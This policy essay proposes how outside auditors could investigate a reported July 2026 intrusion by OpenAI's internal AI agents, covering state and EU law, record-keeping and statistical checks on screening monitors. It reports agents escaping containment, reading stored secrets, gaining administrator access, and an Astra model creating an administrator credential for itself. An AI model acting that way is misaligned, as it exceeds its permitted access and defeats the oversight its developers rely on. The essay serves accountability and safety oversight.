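Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Next Web points out that these duties begin when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the model that carried out most of the July intrusion. That model was for internal research only. OpenAI might still have had to report the role of its public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but an auditor who could follow only Sol's agents would miss nearly all the agents involved.

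The American laws are better suited to internal models. New York and Illinois define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, so if Sol is above the threshold, the research model probably is too. Large developers must also send both states a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

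New York's law, however, applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A public chatbot meets that condition, but a research model that a few employees use in California might not.

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, and describes any material departures and the reasons for them. The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls and explain what information the auditor examined. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

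This audit could partly overlap with a follow-up audit. The framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor could ask for examples. But the audit does not have to cover the duty to report those incidents, which is in a different section of the law. Oddly, Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law instead only if that law also requires audits of incident reporting.

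The rules on independence are sensible but incomplete. They bar financial interests and payment by result, but the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. The developer also doesn't have to say whether it accepted the auditor's recommendations. A good auditor would check the following year whether the developer had followed them, but the law doesn't require this.

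Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. The law itself requires keeping it for as long as the model "is deployed" plus five years. It defines deploying as making a model available to outsiders, so it is unclear how the period would apply to a model used only inside the company. The rule covers the auditor's report but not the transcripts and alerts behind it.

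The Illinois provision closest to a duty to follow up warnings covers reports by employees. A large developer must let staff who work on critical safety incidents report serious dangers anonymously. Each month it must update the person who made the report on the investigation and what the company has done. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses them.

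If this rule had applied to the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring, there might now be a dated record of what the company did. They would have needed to use the formal process, hold jobs the law covers, and believe in good faith that the danger was catastrophic. New York's law has no such process.

### California's auditors

California is preparing to regulate auditors before it requires developers to hire any. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits, with the results going to the attorney general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records that legislators dropped this requirement and removed audit requirements from several other bills. Business groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed procedures and no body to discipline bad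 auditors.

Two laws approved on 9 September 2026 respond to that complaint. Under SB 813, a state agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". It must also create procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work, keep poor records or have conflicts of interest. But no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

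The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. That was better protection, because an auditor who hopes to be hired soon after the audit has much the same conflict as one already negotiating.

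The first compulsory audits under these laws will not begin until 2028. Companies may well buy more audits in 2027, which an analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Proposals for stronger checks

In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, published a draft federal law that would come closer to meeting the five needs. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. According to the committee's summary, the auditor would assess how well the developer reduces the risks it detects, and would have timely access to unredacted materials, records and staff. Interviewing staff would be much better than auditing documents alone, because so much about the late-May warning depends on who told whom. This was a discussion draft, so Congress could change it or never vote on it.

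Anthropic published its own proposal the same month. Evaluators would read a developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models, and get "reasonable responses" to their questions. They could publish criticism of the developer, including its conduct during the review. This would remove one weakness of METR's assessment, which OpenAI could redact. But the review would still start from the developer's own account of its risks. Evaluators could ask about earlier warnings but would have no stated right to see the alerts and decide which ones mattered.

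### Investigators who can demand records

After an accident, law enforcement can get records that no auditor has a right to see. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to call for more details about the intrusion. According to The Next Web, they also told the company to preserve its documents. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena on 24 August, two days before OpenAI published its technical report.

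A subpoena, which is a legal demand for evidence, could obtain the responders' notes from 27 June and the messages about restarting the tests. But an attorney general has to decide whether someone broke the law, and a company can handle a warning badly without breaking it. Prosecutors may also keep what they find confidential or settle before they have traced every warning. Their order to preserve documents may be what helps a later audit most, provided it came before anything important was deleted.

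### A workable audit

A better system would start before anyone knew whether a near miss would lead to an accident. The design below uses methods that work in other industries.

#### What should trigger it

An audit should begin when a model enters a system without the owner's permission. It should also begin when agents defeat the same kind of containment twice within a year, even if they do no harm. Single escapes would go into a log that the auditor samples at the next regular audit.

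The repeat rule would have applied to OpenAI when it discovered the takeover on 5 July, because staff had already seen agents reach the internet in late May. An outsider could not have finished an audit in the six days before the intrusion began, but the rule would have frozen the records and could have required a senior manager to approve the restart in writing.

#### Which records to keep

The developer would keep these records for every run in which agents use tools:

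- transcripts of what each agent did and wrote, including its reasoning and its messages to other agents
- the agent's instructions, the exact version of the model, and a list of the safeguards that were switched on
- network logs, which show where an agent went even if its transcript is misleading
- every alert, with the name of the person who closed it and the reason
- decisions to start, stop or restart a run
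- in training, what the model received rewards for

One year is a reasonable minimum for keeping transcripts. Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months, so a developer that deleted transcripts after 90 days might have lost the evidence. Once an audit starts, nobody should delete anything relevant until it ends.

The records also have to be stored where agents cannot reach them. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems. There is no public sign that the agents changed any logs, but an auditor could trust the logs more if a copy had gone straight to a separate store that nobody could edit.

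#### How to search millions of actions

Suppose a developer has kept one million agent sessions, each containing dozens of actions. People can't read them all, so a screening model checks them and flags 5,000. Reviewers examine those and confirm that an agent got around a restriction in 300 of them.

The auditor needs to know the miss rate, the share of relevant sessions that the screening model failed to flag. Before the search, she hides 200 altered copies of known cases among the million. The model flags 170 of them:

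30 ÷ 200 = 15 per cent missed

If it misses real cases at the same rate, there are about 300 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 353 in total, and 53 remain hidden.

That estimate holds only for behaviour that resembles the planted cases. So she also draws 3,000 of the 995,000 unflagged sessions at random and has people read them. They find two more cases, which suggests a much larger number:

2 ÷ 3,000 × 995,000 ≈ 663 hidden cases

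The miss rate would then be 663 ÷ 963, or about 69 per cent. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two cases, and the true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 2,400. But if only 53 had been missed, the chance of finding two or more in a sample of this size would be about 1 per cent. The agents were probably doing something that the planted cases did not represent. The auditor should work out what the two sessions have in common, change the search and run it again.

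At 20 minutes a session, reading the random sample would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months, which a large developer can afford. The screening model should ideally come from another company, since METR had to rely partly on one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model could run on the developer's own computers so that the transcripts never leave them.

OpenAI says that it ran its automatic review system on some of the July sessions and that the system would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but an auditor would also want to know how many dangerous actions the system would have let through, because the result is hard to interpret without a miss rate.

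#### Who checks the fixes

Someone outside the developer should test each important corrective action under working conditions, then test it again six to twelve months later. OpenAI found, for example, that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the settings and instructions of the public ChatGPT, so the tester would have to try the models in the kind of environment from which the July agents escaped.

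Confirming a hundredfold reduction also takes many runs. If a model had compromised infrastructure in 5 per cent of runs, a reduction that large would lower the rate to 0.05 per cent. The tester would need about 6,000 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than that.

#### What to publish

The main public product should be a list of warnings. Each entry would give the warning's date, a one-sentence description, the auditor's verdict, the corrective action and its current status, with separate codes for "promised", "done" and "independently verified". The developer would update the list every quarter until no items were open. The auditor would publish the miss rate and describe any records she could not see.

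Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, would go further. According to The Next Web, he thinks the law should require companies to publish the agents' traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outside researchers could then check the auditor's work and might notice things she missed. But raw traces can contain passwords, private data and working methods of attack. It would be safer to publish selected extracts after the affected companies have fixed the flaws.

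### Objections

A developer's lawyers may say that legal privilege protects the investigation, but the audit can leave legal advice alone and work from records that staff made as part of their ordinary work. In American law, privilege generally covers confidential communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. Advice about whether the company is liable for ignoring an alert from 27 June would usually be privileged, but the alert itself does not become privileged because a lawyer later reads it.

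An honest audit could help people sue the developer. SB 813 makes an audit that follows a recognised standard relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI. A company with a good audit would welcome that, but one that expected a bad result might avoid an audit altogether. This is a strong argument for making the audit compulsory after a serious incident.

Security is a legitimate reason to limit what an auditor takes away, but a weaker reason to limit what she sees. Illinois lets developers require her to work on their premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Developers must usually explain the redactions in anything they publish. But strict limits on notes could make a follow-up audit impossible, because the auditor has to compare hundreds of dated records. Letting her do her own analysis on a computer that stays in a locked room would protect the developer's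 secrets and still allow her to do the audit.

The only close precedent for the cost is METR and Redwood's short assessment, which involved $400,000 worth of model access. A full audit would cost much more, perhaps several million dollars. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million would be 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, which is substantial but not ruinous. The penalties may be too low. A developer that skips its first required audit in Illinois faces a fine of at most $1 million, which could be less than the cost of the audit.

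Finally, a developer may retire the model before anyone can check whether a fix works. OpenAI was already preparing to release its next model, Astra, when it published its account of the July intrusion. The developer should keep a secure working copy of any model involved in an incident until the audit closes, so the tester can repeat what happened.

Replacing the model may not remove the danger. Axios describes how, on 19 July, an internal model from the Astra family came across signing keys left behind by earlier agents' activity and used them to create an administrator credential for itself. The new model had inherited a weakness from the old ones through their shared environment. An auditor should therefore never accept "we no longer use that model" as proof that a warning is closed. She should mark the action as superseded and require the developer to run the same test on the replacement.
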